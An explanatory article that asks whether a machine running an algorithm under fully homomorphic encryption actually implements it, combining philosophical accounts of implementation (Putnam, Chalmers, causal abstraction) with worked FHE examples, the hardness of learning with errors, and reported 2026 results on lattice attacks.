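# Does an encrypted or obfuscated computation run the underlying algorithm?

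## What does it mean for a physical system to run an algorithm?

In the philosophy of computation, a physical system implements an algorithm when it runs that algorithm. A pocket calculator implements a procedure for addition, and most people would deny that a stone does. An implementation criterion is a rule that determines which physical systems implement which algorithms. Philosophers have proposed many such criteria since the 1960s but have not agreed on one.

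Two techniques from cryptography are hard test cases for any rule for deciding whether a physical system runs an algorithm. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a machine compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Program obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works while preserving the function it computes. In both cases, a machine produces an algorithm's results, but it is unclear whether the machine runs that algorithm.

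### States, traces and mappings

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions. Its state at any point in its execution is the full set of values that, together with any new input, determines what happens next. Its trace is the sequence of states it passes through on a given input. For example, a two-bit counter has four states (00, 01, 10 and 11), and its one instruction is to add one, returning to 00 after 11. Starting from 00, its trace is 00, 01, 10, 11, 00 and so on. The counter is defined without reference to voltages, gears or anything else physical, so we need a way to connect it to a physical system.

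The oldest proposal is a mapping, a function from the system's physical states to the algorithm's states. Suppose an engineer builds the counter from two memory cells, each holding between 0 and 5 volts. The mapping f assigns 0 to a cell below 2.5 volts and 1 to a cell above it, so many physical states map to each state of the counter.

Now picture a square. At the top left is the present physical state p, with the cells at 0.2 and 4.9 volts. At the top right is the state that the circuit's physics produces a moment later, with the cells at 4.8 and 0.1 volts. Directly below them are the counter states that f assigns, 01 on the left and 10 on the right. Two routes lead from the top left corner to the bottom right: let the circuit run and then read it, or read the circuit and then add one. The square "commutes" if both routes end in the same place. With D for the physical dynamics and T for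 the algorithm's rule, the condition is

f(D(p)) = T(f(p)).

Mathematicians call this kind of structure-preserving map a homomorphism, and *The Algebraic View of Computation* (Egri-Nagy, 2017) bases a theory of computers on it. Someone who cannot solve a problem by hand encodes it into a physical system with the same structure, lets the system run, and decodes the result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces the simple mapping account to papers by Hilary Putnam from the 1960s. On this account, a system implements an algorithm if a mapping of any kind takes the system's successive physical states to the algorithm's successive states. The mapping only has to fit what the system actually does. For example, if the algorithm goes from 01 to 10, then whenever the system is in a state that maps to 01, it next enters one that maps to 10.

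### The triviality argument

Putnam later showed how little this requires. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). A finite automaton, such as the counter, is a machine with a fixed, finite number of states.

The proof rests mainly on the physical premise that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings leave it slightly different at every moment. For a rock between 12:00 and 12:05, let r1 be the set of all total states it passes through in the first minute, r2 the set for the second, and so on up to r5. Since no total state recurs, the sets do not overlap, and anyone can write a table.

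| Time | State of the rock | Counter counting up | Counter counting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | r1 | 00 | 00 |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | r2 | 01 | 11 |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | r3 | 10 | 10 |
| 12:03 to 12:04 | r4 | 11 | 01 |
| 12:04 to 12:05 | r5 | 00 | 00 |

In the third column, 00 corresponds to the rock being in state r1 or r5, and under this mapping the rock goes through the counter's trace. The last column maps the same five minutes of the rock's states to a backward count. If we divided the time more finely, we could map the rock's states to the trace of a chess program in the same way. According to the triviality argument, nearly every object therefore implements nearly every algorithm if any mapping is allowed.

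In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler argument. He wrote that the wall behind his back was implementing WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the structure of the program. Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result, for instance by requiring causal relations among the program's states. His main objection was that zeros and ones are not physical features like mass, since a state counts as a 0 only because somebody treats it as one. *Computation in Context* (2024) partly agrees, holding that a system implements computations only relative to a "labelling scheme", a way of regarding it computationally. But it argues that there can be good grounds for choosing one scheme over another, and that relative to such a scheme there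 is little reason to think computation trivial.

If the triviality argument is sound, almost every physical system runs the algorithm, so saying that a machine runs it conveys no information. The encrypted machine would run the algorithm, but that answer would be useless, because the table the machine stands on would run it too.

### Causal and counterfactual conditions

Most philosophers have responded by restricting the mapping. The best-known restrictions come from David Chalmers, who argued in *On Implementing a Computation* (1994) that a system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. If the system were in a state that maps to 01, however it got there, it would have to go reliably into one that maps to 10. It is not enough that it happened to do so in the actual run. The same must hold for every transition in the algorithm,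 including those that the actual run never reaches.

The rock meets neither condition. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have entered total states that the table does not list. If a run visits only some of an algorithm's states, the table also has no entries for the rest. Putnam matched only a single trace, which is much less than an algorithm. Egri-Nagy makes the same objection in algebraic terms, arguing that an encoding chosen to fit one sequence of transitions is unlikely to fit another, so it is not a homomorphism.

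*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) shows that counterfactual conditions alone exclude less than one might hope. An object meets all the conditions for every automaton that takes no input if it contains a clock, a part that steps reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock supplies the succession of states, and each new dial setting supplies a starting point for states that the actual run missed.

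It is harder for an arbitrary system to count as implementing an automaton with inputs, because the system must also respond correctly to inputs it never received. But a system with a dial and a memory of all its past inputs implements every automaton with the same outward behaviour. If such a system answers zero to every input, it would count as running an elaborate test for prime numbers that always ends by printing zero. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive and does not try to explain it away.

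His remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components, as the counter's state is a list of two bits. Each component must correspond to a distinct region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the algorithm's rules prescribe. An automaton with 1,000 components of ten possible values each has 10^1000 possible states, and the rules constrain what must follow each one, so there is no reason to expect a wall to satisfy so many constraints.

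Chalmers leaves two problems open. First, some absurd systems still meet his criteria in principle, namely those in which every part keeps a record of every other part. Even with only three components, such a system would have to grow about 5 × 10^47 times larger in 100 steps. Second, the demand for distinct regions may be too strict. In an ordinary computer with virtual memory, a variable's value can move from one place to another, and we still say the computer is running its program.

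Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the causal approach a more exact form, built on interventions. Call the physical system L and the algorithm H. Let i be an intervention on L, such as forcing one memory cell to 5 volts, and let ω(i) be the matching intervention on H, such as setting one bit to 1. The mapping τ must then satisfy

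τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

The condition is that if we disturb the physical system, let it run and translate the outcome, we get what the algorithm would have given after the corresponding disturbance. The earlier commuting square must now commute for a whole class of interferences as well as for the undisturbed run. Which mappings to admit is a separate question, and the three authors treat it as separate.

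In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a 2002 rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop gives up Putnam's claim about every automaton but defends a weaker result of the same kind.

### Limits on the mapping and weights for it

Another repair is to limit how much of the computation the mapping can do. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), imagines someone using a waterfall to help play chess. If physics is reversible, the waterfall takes n different starting states to n different final states. Someone who labels the starting states 1 to n can then label the final states so that the waterfall "computes" any rearrangement of those numbers, including one that encodes good chess moves. But to use the waterfall, the player has to encode a position in the water and read the move back out. Aaronson conjectures that any program that could do this encoding and decoding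 could be replaced by one that plays equally well without the waterfall, in similar time and memory. On this view, a mapping is evidence of implementation only if a machine too weak to solve the problem could still compute the mapping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland had earlier raised a related objection, that whoever writes Putnam's table needs the algorithm's trace first and fits the rock to it afterwards.

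Another approach is to weigh mappings instead of accepting or rejecting them. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) ranks a system's competing computational mappings by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the mapping. The engineer's rule about 2.5 volts takes one line however long the circuit runs, whereas a table of arbitrary entries grows by a row every minute. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* applies a similar idea to conscious beings, treated as patterns of information. It starts from the universal distribution, in which the weight of a string of bits is the probability that a universal computer outputs it when given a random program. Roughly, a pattern whose shortest description is n bits long gets a weight of 1/2ⁿ.

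A mapping with a short description can still take a lot of computation to apply. "Read the time off the rock, then run the counter for that many steps" is a brief instruction even for a run of a billion years, and the rock only keeps time. A limit on computing effort penalises this mapping, but description length alone does not. Millhouse adds a counterfactual condition to the measure of simplicity, and a bare clock fails that condition if the algorithm takes inputs.

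### The encrypted case

Suppose an engineer encrypts the input to an algorithm and has a machine process it under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). The machine returns an encrypted result that decrypts to the algorithm's output. It succeeds because people designed it to carry out that algorithm, which makes it a far better candidate for running the algorithm than the rock. But without the secret key, the machine's states look like noise, and nobody knows a practical way to find the algorithm's states in them. The key may be very far away or may no longer exist.

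Whether such a machine runs the algorithm matters to any agent that has to find itself in a physical model of the world. Some idealised models of reasoning, such as AIXI, avoid the problem by placing the agent outside the world, with one channel for observations and another for actions. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, and its best theory may describe every particle and circuit without indicating which of them make up the agent. To predict its observations, the agent has to identify where its algorithm runs, which requires an implementation criterion. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a formal theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, addresses this task, known as naturalized induction.

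Suppose the agent's model contains two data centres, one running its program openly and the other running it under encryption. If the encrypted run counts as running the program, the agent has to consider that it may be in the second data centre and that its decision will be made in both; otherwise, it can ignore that possibility. If the agent relied on the simple mapping account, it would find itself in every rock, with every possible future, so it could not predict anything.

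### Implementation and consciousness

Much of the literature on implementation is about minds, and the two subjects need to be separated. Putnam was arguing against the theory that mental states are computational states. The argument usually has two premises: anything that runs the right program has a mind, and a rock runs every program. It follows that a rock has a mind, which few people will accept. Searle rejects the first premise, arguing that formal symbols do not by themselves mean anything. Chalmers accepts the first premise, which he calls computational sufficiency, and rejects the second.

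Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, asks what implementation is before asking how it relates to the mind. Digestion shows why these questions are separate. A stomach implements some computation, as every physical system does, but that is not what makes it digest, and another device could implement the same computation without digesting anything. Similarly, someone could consistently hold that an encrypted simulation of a brain runs the brain's algorithm but feels nothing.

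Tim Maudlin asked in 1989 whether blocking a connection that is idle throughout a run could change or remove a system's conscious experience, and suggested that it could not. By Chalmers's conditions, blocking that connection does change which automaton the system implements, because it changes what the system would have done in other circumstances. A reader who agrees with Maudlin has a reason to doubt that experience depends on implementation, but no reason to doubt that the blocked system implements a different automaton.

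## What happens inside a computer that works on encrypted data?

A computer ordinarily has to decrypt data before computing on it. According to ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos pointed out an exception in 1978. In the encryption scheme RSA, multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the product of the two plaintexts, so a machine can multiply numbers that it cannot read. A scheme that allowed every computation would let people hand confidential data to machines they do not trust. Nobody had a plausible one until 2009, when Craig Gentry presented the first fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) scheme.

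### Four procedures and a condition

An FHE scheme consists of four procedures. Key generation turns random bits into a secret key, a public key and an evaluation key. Encryption uses the public key and some fresh random bits to turn a plaintext x into a ciphertext Enc(x). Evaluation takes a function f and the ciphertext and, with the help of the evaluation key, produces a new ciphertext. Decryption uses the secret key to turn a ciphertext back into a plaintext. The scheme is correct if

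Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x).

Encrypting the input, computing on the ciphertext and decrypting the result must give the same answer as computing f directly. This requirement has the same form as the commuting square for mappings, but it constrains only the input and the final output, not the steps between them.

An evaluator could meet the condition as stated without computing f. After *My long, complexity-theoretic journey* (Aaronson, June 2009) reported Gentry's result, a reader asked how it differed from attaching a description of f to the ciphertext and leaving all the computing to whoever decrypts it. The lecture notes *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Barak, 2011) rule this out with a stronger definition, which requires the evaluator's output to be statistically indistinguishable from a fresh encryption of the answer f(x). A fresh encryption of the answer contains no instructions for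 finding it, so the evaluator must do the computation.

The evaluator receives f as a circuit, a fixed network of gates that each combine two bits. Any function can be built from two kinds of gate. Exclusive or (XOR) gives 1 when its two input bits differ, and AND gives 1 when both are 1. XOR adds the bits and keeps only whether the sum is odd, while AND multiplies them. A scheme that can add and multiply encrypted bits can therefore compute any function of them.

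### A scheme small enough to work by hand

In 2010 Marten van Dijk, Gentry, Shai Halevi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan published a scheme that uses only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, we pick a large random number q and a small random number r and compute

c = pq + 2r + m.

To decrypt, we divide c by p and check whether the remainder is odd: m = (c mod p) mod 2. This removes the multiple of p and leaves 2r + m, which is odd exactly when m is 1. This remainder is the ciphertext's noise.

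Let p be 1001. With q = 7 and r = 2, the bit 1 becomes 7012. With q = 12 and r = 3, the same bit becomes 12019. Someone without the key can add and multiply these two numbers.

| Ciphertext | In terms of p | Noise | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7012 | 7 × 1001 + 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 12019 | 12 × 1001 + 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Sum: 19031 | 19 × 1001 + 12 | 12 | 0 (1 XOR 1) |
| Product: 84277228 | 84193 × 1001 + 35 | 35 | 1 (1 AND 1) |

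The noise makes the scheme secure. Without it, encryptions of 0 would be exact multiples of p, such as 7007 and 12012, and Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers would quickly return 1001. That method fails when the numbers are only close to multiples of p. The scheme's security depends on the assumption that, for large enough numbers, no other efficient method succeeds either. The public key is a collection of encryptions of 0 that the owner publishes. Anyone can then encrypt a bit by adding a random selection of them to it.

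The two-bit counter also runs under this scheme. At each step, the new low bit is the old low bit XOR 1, and the new high bit is the old high bit XOR the old low bit. Suppose the owner encrypts the state 01 as 9015 for the high bit (9 × 1001 + 6, an encryption of 0) and 7012 for the low bit. At each step, the evaluator adds the low ciphertext to the high one, then adds 1 to the low one.

| Step | High ciphertext | Noise | Low ciphertext | Noise | Decrypted state |
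|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9015 | 6 | 7012 | 5 | 01 |
| 1 | 16027 | 11 | 7013 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 23040 | 17 | 7014 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 30054 | 24 | 7015 | 8 | 00 |

The machine's memory contains only the two columns of ciphertexts. Working out the other columns takes the number 1001.

In a bitwise scheme like this one, each bit of the algorithm's state has its own ciphertext, and each gate of the circuit has its own operation on ciphertexts. Some later schemes pack a list of numbers into one ciphertext, so one operation on it acts on the whole list.

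### Noise and bootstrapping

The encrypted counter works for 40 steps. At the 41st, the noise in the high ciphertext reaches 1031, which is more than p. The remainder after division is then 30 instead of 1031, and the bit decrypts to 0 when it should be 1. Multiplication uses up the room much faster, because it multiplies the noises together. If we square the product ciphertext from the first table, its noise goes from 35 to 1225, the remainder is 224, and "1 AND 1" decrypts to 0. (Schemes that allow negative noise reach the limit at p/2.)

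A larger key allows more noise but does not remove the limit. If p has 10,000 binary digits and the noise in a fresh ciphertext has 100, multiplying about 100 fresh ciphertexts produces noise about as large as p. Such schemes are only "somewhat" homomorphic, but they can handle bounded tasks such as filtering spam.

The owner of the secret key could reset the noise by decrypting the ciphertext and encrypting the result again. Gentry found a way for the evaluator to reset it without the key. Decryption is a computation that takes the bits of the key and the ciphertext and returns a plaintext bit. It therefore has a circuit of XOR and AND gates, which the evaluator can run under encryption like any other circuit. For the ciphertext 84277228, with its noise of 35, this would go as follows.

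1. In advance, the owner encrypts each bit of the secret key separately. In binary, 1001 is 1111101001, so the evaluator receives ten ciphertexts.
2. The evaluator writes 84277228 in binary, which takes 27 bits, and treats each of them as a ciphertext without noise. This is legitimate because the number 1 is a valid encryption of the bit 1, with q and r both zero, and the number 0 is likewise an encryption of 0.
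3. The evaluator runs the decryption circuit on these 37 ciphertexts. On the unencrypted key the circuit would return 1, so the encrypted run returns an encryption of 1.

The new ciphertext encrypts the same bit as the old one. The decryption circuit removes the old noise of 35, so the new noise comes only from the encrypted key bits and the circuit's gates. Gentry called this bootstrapping. An evaluator that repeats it often enough can keep computing indefinitely.

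Bootstrapping works only if the decryption circuit is simple enough to run without its noise passing the limit. A key as small as 1001 leaves far too little room for that noise. Barak notes that the ordinary decryption circuit is too complex even with large keys, and that the scheme needs a further change to "squash" it.

Because of bootstrapping, the evaluator's machine holds the secret key, but only in encrypted form, and decrypting it requires the key itself.

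### What encryption hides

The standard of secrecy for these schemes is semantic security. Suppose a tester receives the public key and a ciphertext that encrypts 0 or 1 with equal probability. The scheme is semantically secure if the tester has no efficient way to guess the bit correctly noticeably more than half the time. A margin is noticeable if it is at least one over some polynomial in the security parameter.

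Encryption has to be randomized for this to hold. If the bit 0 had only one ciphertext, the tester could recognize it by encrypting a 0 and comparing. Aaronson mentions a 2002 result by van Dam, Hallgren and Ip that a quantum computer could break any fully homomorphic scheme that encrypts without randomness. Gentry's scheme uses randomness, so the result doesn't apply to it.

The definition covers single ciphertexts, but the protection extends to everything the evaluator does, because the machine computes all its later states efficiently from the input ciphertexts and the keys it was given. If an efficient procedure could tell from the full record of a run whether the input was x or another plaintext of the same length, an attacker could break the original encryption by running the evaluation on a ciphertext and applying the procedure to the record. A log of every memory cell at every moment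 is therefore no more readable than the input ciphertexts.

This protection limits what anyone can work out in a reasonable time, but it does not remove the information. Someone with unlimited time could generate every possible key pair until one matched the public key, then decrypt the whole run. With a security parameter of 128, the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps.

Bootstrapping with a single key requires publishing the secret key encrypted under itself, and ordinary semantic security does not guarantee that this is safe. Barak calls the extra assumption circular security and considers it reasonable, since nobody knows an attack that exploits such a ciphertext in a natural encryption scheme. Using a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, avoids the assumption, but the key material grows with the depth of the circuit.

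### What the evaluator can read

In the basic setting, only the data is secret. The computer is given the circuit unencrypted, so anyone who inspects the machine can learn that it is running, for example, a face-recognition program, but not whose face it has been given.

The owner can also hide the program by treating it as data. A universal circuit takes a program's description and its data as inputs, and returns what the program would output. Similarly, an ordinary processor is fixed hardware that runs whatever program is in its memory. If the owner encrypts both inputs, the evaluator's circuit reveals only upper limits on the program's size and running time. The result stays encrypted too, whereas anyone can read the output of an obfuscated program.

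The evaluator also cannot follow branches in the usual way. An ordinary computer that reaches the instruction "if b, then x, otherwise y" checks b and computes only one of the two. Under encryption the machine cannot check b. It computes both and combines them as

(b AND x) XOR ((b XOR 1) AND y),

which equals x when b is 1 and y when b is 0. The result it does not need is multiplied by an encrypted 0. For the same reason, a loop has to run for a number of rounds fixed in advance, and a search of a database has to touch every record. If a chess program would analyse one of two replies depending on the position, its encrypted version analyses both. The encrypted run thus includes computations that the plain run would have skipped.

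### Learning with errors

Most FHE schemes now rest on a different problem, learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Someone picks a secret list of numbers and publishes equations about it that are all slightly wrong. With two secret numbers, and arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by 17, the equations might be

2s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 8
11s₁ + 4s₂ ≈ 1
6s₁ + 9s₂ ≈ 13,

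where each right-hand side is off by at most 1. The secret here is s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 5. If the equations were exact, school algebra would solve them for any number of unknowns. With errors, each step of the algebra combines the errors from earlier steps, and after enough steps they swamp the answer. For two unknowns we can simply try all 289 possibilities, but for many hundreds of unknowns and a larger modulus (the number we divide by, here 17) no efficient method is known.

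To encrypt a bit, the sender takes such an equation and adds about half the modulus to the right-hand side if the bit is 1. Someone who knows the secret can then compute the left-hand side and compare it with the right. The bit is 0 if the two sides nearly agree and 1 if they differ by about half the modulus. The errors in the equations are the noise, which grows during computation as it does in the whole-number scheme.

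Solving LWE amounts to finding the point nearest a given target in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Regev's *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2024 version) proves that an efficient solution to LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for even the hardest instances of certain standard lattice problems. This is unusually strong support for LWE's hardness, because a cipher can fail if its random keys happen to be easy cases of a hard problem. The theorem rules this out for LWE, provided that those lattice problems are hard for quantum computers.

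Plain LWE needs large tables of numbers. Practical schemes save space with a structured variant, Ring-LWE, in which a polynomial replaces a whole table. *CKKS — Addition and Multiplication* (Kun, 2026) describes one such scheme, CKKS, which computes approximately on real numbers. A ciphertext is a pair of polynomials (c₀, c₁) with N coefficients each, and a person with the secret polynomial s decrypts it by computing c₀ + c₁s, which equals the message plus a small error. Adding two ciphertexts means adding their polynomials. Multiplying them produces three polynomials, which require both s and s² to decrypt. The evaluator reduces these to two with an evaluation key that contains an encryption of s². The machine again holds material derived from the secret key, but only in encrypted form.

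### Sizes and speed

Suppose each polynomial has N = 32,768 coefficients of 880 bits each, a realistic scale for long computations. A ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, so it takes up 2 × 32,768 × 880 bits, or about 7.2 megabytes, and can hold up to 16,384 numbers. The public key, also a pair of polynomials, is the same size, and evaluation keys are considerably larger. The secret key takes up only about 52,000 bits, or 6.5 kilobytes, because its coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1.

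The whole-number scheme takes up far more space. In Barak's version, p has n binary digits and the random multiplier has about n⁴, so for n = 100 a single encrypted bit is about 12 megabytes long.

Gentry's early FHE scheme took about 30 minutes to compute one logic gate on standard hardware, according to an ACM Queue article from the early 2020s. An ordinary chip takes less than a billionth of a second, so the encrypted gate was more than a trillion times slower. Researchers have since found much faster schemes and ways to bootstrap less often. Even so, according to the article, FHE still had to become at least a million times faster for commercial use, and specialised chips were expected to provide that speed-up.

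### The assumptions in late 2026

Nobody has proved that LWE is hard. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because anyone who guesses the secret can quickly check the guess against the equations. Confidence in LWE comes from Regev's theorem and from the failure of attacks. The survey *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) gives estimates of roughly 2^(0.292d) steps on an ordinary computer and 2^(0.257d) on a quantum one for the leading lattice attacks in dimension d. For d = 400, that is about 2^117 and 2^103 steps.

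In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler refutation followed within a month. ETH held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part conditions. Theorists had used versions of ETH to show that some lattice problems take exponential time, and those theorems have now lost their premise. But they concerned nearly exact solutions, while cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding much rougher ones. FHE schemes assume directly that LWE is hard and never depended on ETH.

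The new algorithms for 3-SAT can, however, be used to attack LWE. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, encodes Ring-LWE as a network of logical constraints and applies the method from the refutation. For a network of size M, this reduces the exponent in the running time from about M to about M/√(log M). When M is a million, that divides the exponent by four or five, ignoring constants. The constants are so large that the derivation finds no practical key size at which the attack would give an advantage. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) uses a different method to make a similarly small improvement against plain LWE, for certain combinations of modulus and error. Both running times still grow faster than any polynomial,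 so neither algorithm is efficient in the sense used to define semantic security.

A quantum algorithm that Anthropic published at the end of November is more serious. It solves Ring-LWE and a related problem, Module-LWE, in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n), where n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial. For n = 1,024, that is 2^100, compared with 2^1,024 for an exponential 2^n. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that these structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though plain LWE apparently still does.

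The algorithm is not a practical threat at present. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the algorithm to break the smallest version of the current American encryption standards. According to the same statement, Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers or in quantum attacks on plain LWE. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the advantage appears only for extremely large n, whereas the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024.

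FHE is more exposed than those standards. The polynomials in CKKS belong to the family that the algorithm attacks. They are much longer than those in the standards (32,768 coefficients in the example above), and designers make them even longer to support deeper computations. CIRG notes that the speed-up grows with the number of coefficients. Its estimate of the resources an attack would need covers only the standards, so it does not show how far FHE at its usual sizes is from a feasible quantum attack.

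Plain LWE has survived two claims of an efficient quantum algorithm. Yilei Chen announced one in April 2024 and withdrew it eight days later, after two researchers found an error. Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s inspired the quantum algorithm that breaks RSA, published another in August 2026. Within days Daniel Apon found a gap in the proof, and Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry then showed that the procedure discards too much information to recover the secret efficiently. Simon has not withdrawn the claim, but Fernandez finds that his reply does not remove the obstacle. Some FHE schemes are based on plain LWE, though they have larger keys. An argument that requires an encrypted run to be unreadable by any efficient physical process, including a quantum computer, should therefore assume one of these schemes.

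## Is there a map from the encrypted run to the algorithm's states?

The decryption map assigns states of the algorithm to states of the evaluator. The encrypted counter's first two pairs of ciphertexts decrypt to 01 and 10. Adding one to 01 also gives 10, so the square commutes, meaning that decrypting before or after the step gives the same result.

### The square at every gate

A mapping has to fit every step of the run, which is more than the correctness condition for FHE requires. Actual schemes generally meet this stronger demand because, as Newman (2018) notes in *Further Limitations on Information-Theoretically Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption*, designers usually define evaluation one gate at a time. In the whole-number scheme, take two ciphertexts c₁ = q₁p + n₁ and c₂ = q₂p + n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the noise. Then

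c₁ + c₂ = (q₁ + q₂)p + (n₁ + n₂)

c₁ × c₂ = (a multiple of p) + n₁n₂.

As long as the new noise is smaller than p, decryption finds it as the remainder. Addition computes XOR, because n₁ + n₂ is odd when exactly one of the two is odd, and multiplication computes AND, because the product is odd only when both are. Each gate's output is a valid input for the next gate, so the square commutes through the whole circuit, provided that bootstrapping keeps the noise under the limit.

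Bootstrapping, which resets a ciphertext's noise, adds steps that are not part of the algorithm. During these steps, the evaluator's memory holds encryptions of the decryption routine's intermediate values. The mapping can skip these states and resume at the next gate, as it would have to for an ordinary computer, which takes many clock cycles to run one line of a program.

A mapping is a mathematical function, so it does not depend on anyone knowing it. If the owner of the encrypted counter erased every copy of the key, 1001, dividing the ciphertext 9015 by 1001 would still leave a remainder of 6. On the simple mapping account, the evaluator therefore implements the algorithm even if no one holds the key. But a rock also implements it on that account, so we need to compare the decryption map with the rock's table.

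### A short map that is hard to find

Suppose an algorithm has a 1,000-bit state and runs for a billion steps. The lengths below are approximate, and the key is the one from the CKKS example.

| Mapping | Length | Work needed to read one state |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage threshold, for an ordinary chip | Under 1,000 bits | One comparison per bit |
| Decryption map with the key written in | 52,000 bits for the key, plus a few thousand for the routine | One polynomial multiplication per ciphertext |
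| Table for a rock | At least 1,000,000,000,000 bits | One look-up |
| Rock as a clock, with the algorithm rerun each time | A few thousand bits, plus the algorithm and its input | Up to a billion steps of the algorithm |

The decryption map is short and fast, and its length stays the same however long the run is. It can be even shorter if the owner's software expanded the key from a random seed of, say, 256 bits, because the seed and the expansion routine can then replace the key. By contrast, a mapping from the rock's states to the algorithm's states is either as long as the trace or does all the computing itself.

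Semantic security rules out any efficient procedure for finding the decryption map from a record of the evaluator's memory. Such a procedure would return a fast mapping to the algorithm's true states, which would reveal the input.

We specify a true mapping because anyone can find a false one. We can choose any input, run the algorithm on it unencrypted, and pair each state with the ciphertexts the evaluator held at that moment. The result is Putnam's table again, with ciphertexts in place of the rock's states. We can show that this mapping is false by encrypting a few known bits with the public key, since the table has no entries for the new ciphertexts. A fast mapping that gives the correct bit for every such ciphertext is a decryption procedure, so nobody can find one efficiently without the key.

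The mapping is hard to find even though its form is ordinary. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers who look for algorithms inside neural networks mostly try linear mappings, which multiply each number in the network by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. Decryption in a scheme based on learning with errors also computes a weighted sum, but it keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, then rounds. Regression would recover the coefficients from enough noisy examples in ordinary arithmetic, but it fails when only the remainders are kept.

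### Interventions on ciphertexts

The causal accounts require that the transitions would also have held in circumstances that never arose. The evaluator meets this condition because it adds and multiplies whatever numbers are in its memory. In a bitwise scheme, it also meets Chalmers's requirement that the state have distinct parts, since each bit of the algorithm's state has a ciphertext in its own region of memory.

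Geiger and colleagues describe a sharper test, the interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. After one step, the encrypted counter's memory holds 16027 and 7013, which decrypt to 10. To intervene, we replace the second number with 12019, an encryption of 1 from another run. The state is now 11, so the counter should go to 00. The evaluator computes 16027 + 12019 = 28046 and 12019 + 1 = 12020, which leave remainders of 18 and 8. Both are even, so the new state is 00. Without the intervention, it would have been 11.

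None of this requires the secret key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a chosen bit and put the ciphertext into the machine. In this scheme, adding 1 to a ciphertext flips the hidden bit. An experimenter without the secret key can therefore control the run as precisely as the owner can, but cannot read the resulting states.

Cruder interference can break the mapping. If a fault erases the binary digit worth 512 from 7012, the number becomes 6500 and its noise jumps from 5 to 494. The counter then counts correctly for two steps and goes wrong at the third, when the noise in the high ciphertext passes 1001. The mapping must therefore leave out ciphertexts with too much noise. The definition Geiger and colleagues use allows this, since mappings need not cover every physical state. An ordinary memory cell has the same limitation when its voltage is close to the threshold.

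According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed a stricter rule in 2024, that a physical state should reveal exactly as much about the course of a computation as the computational state it maps to. In the encyclopedia's example, a rock warms in the sun and we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1. The mapping fails because each temperature also reveals whether the rock is at the first or second occurrence of its label. The encrypted counter fails for the same reason. Its low ciphertext rises by one at each step, so anyone who knows the starting number can tell the first 01 from the second. Barak's stronger definition of FHE removes this extra information by requiring each output to look statistically like a fresh encryption. A machine that refreshed its ciphertexts to this standard after every step could satisfy the rule.

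Passing interchange interventions is weaker evidence than it seems. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, even under these interventions, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. They also fitted mappings to language models with random, untrained weights. These mappings passed every interchange intervention for an algorithm that identifies who receives something in a sentence, even though the models could not do this task.

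Those researchers fitted each mapping to the algorithm they wanted to find. The owner of an FHE key draws it at random before anyone has to choose an algorithm, and the same key decrypts the run of every program the evaluator executes. Geiger and colleagues respond to the result by keeping a permissive definition of implementation, but they say a good explanation should also hold for inputs nobody has examined yet. The decryption map meets this standard because it also works for encryptions nobody has made yet.

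### What encryption changes in the algorithm

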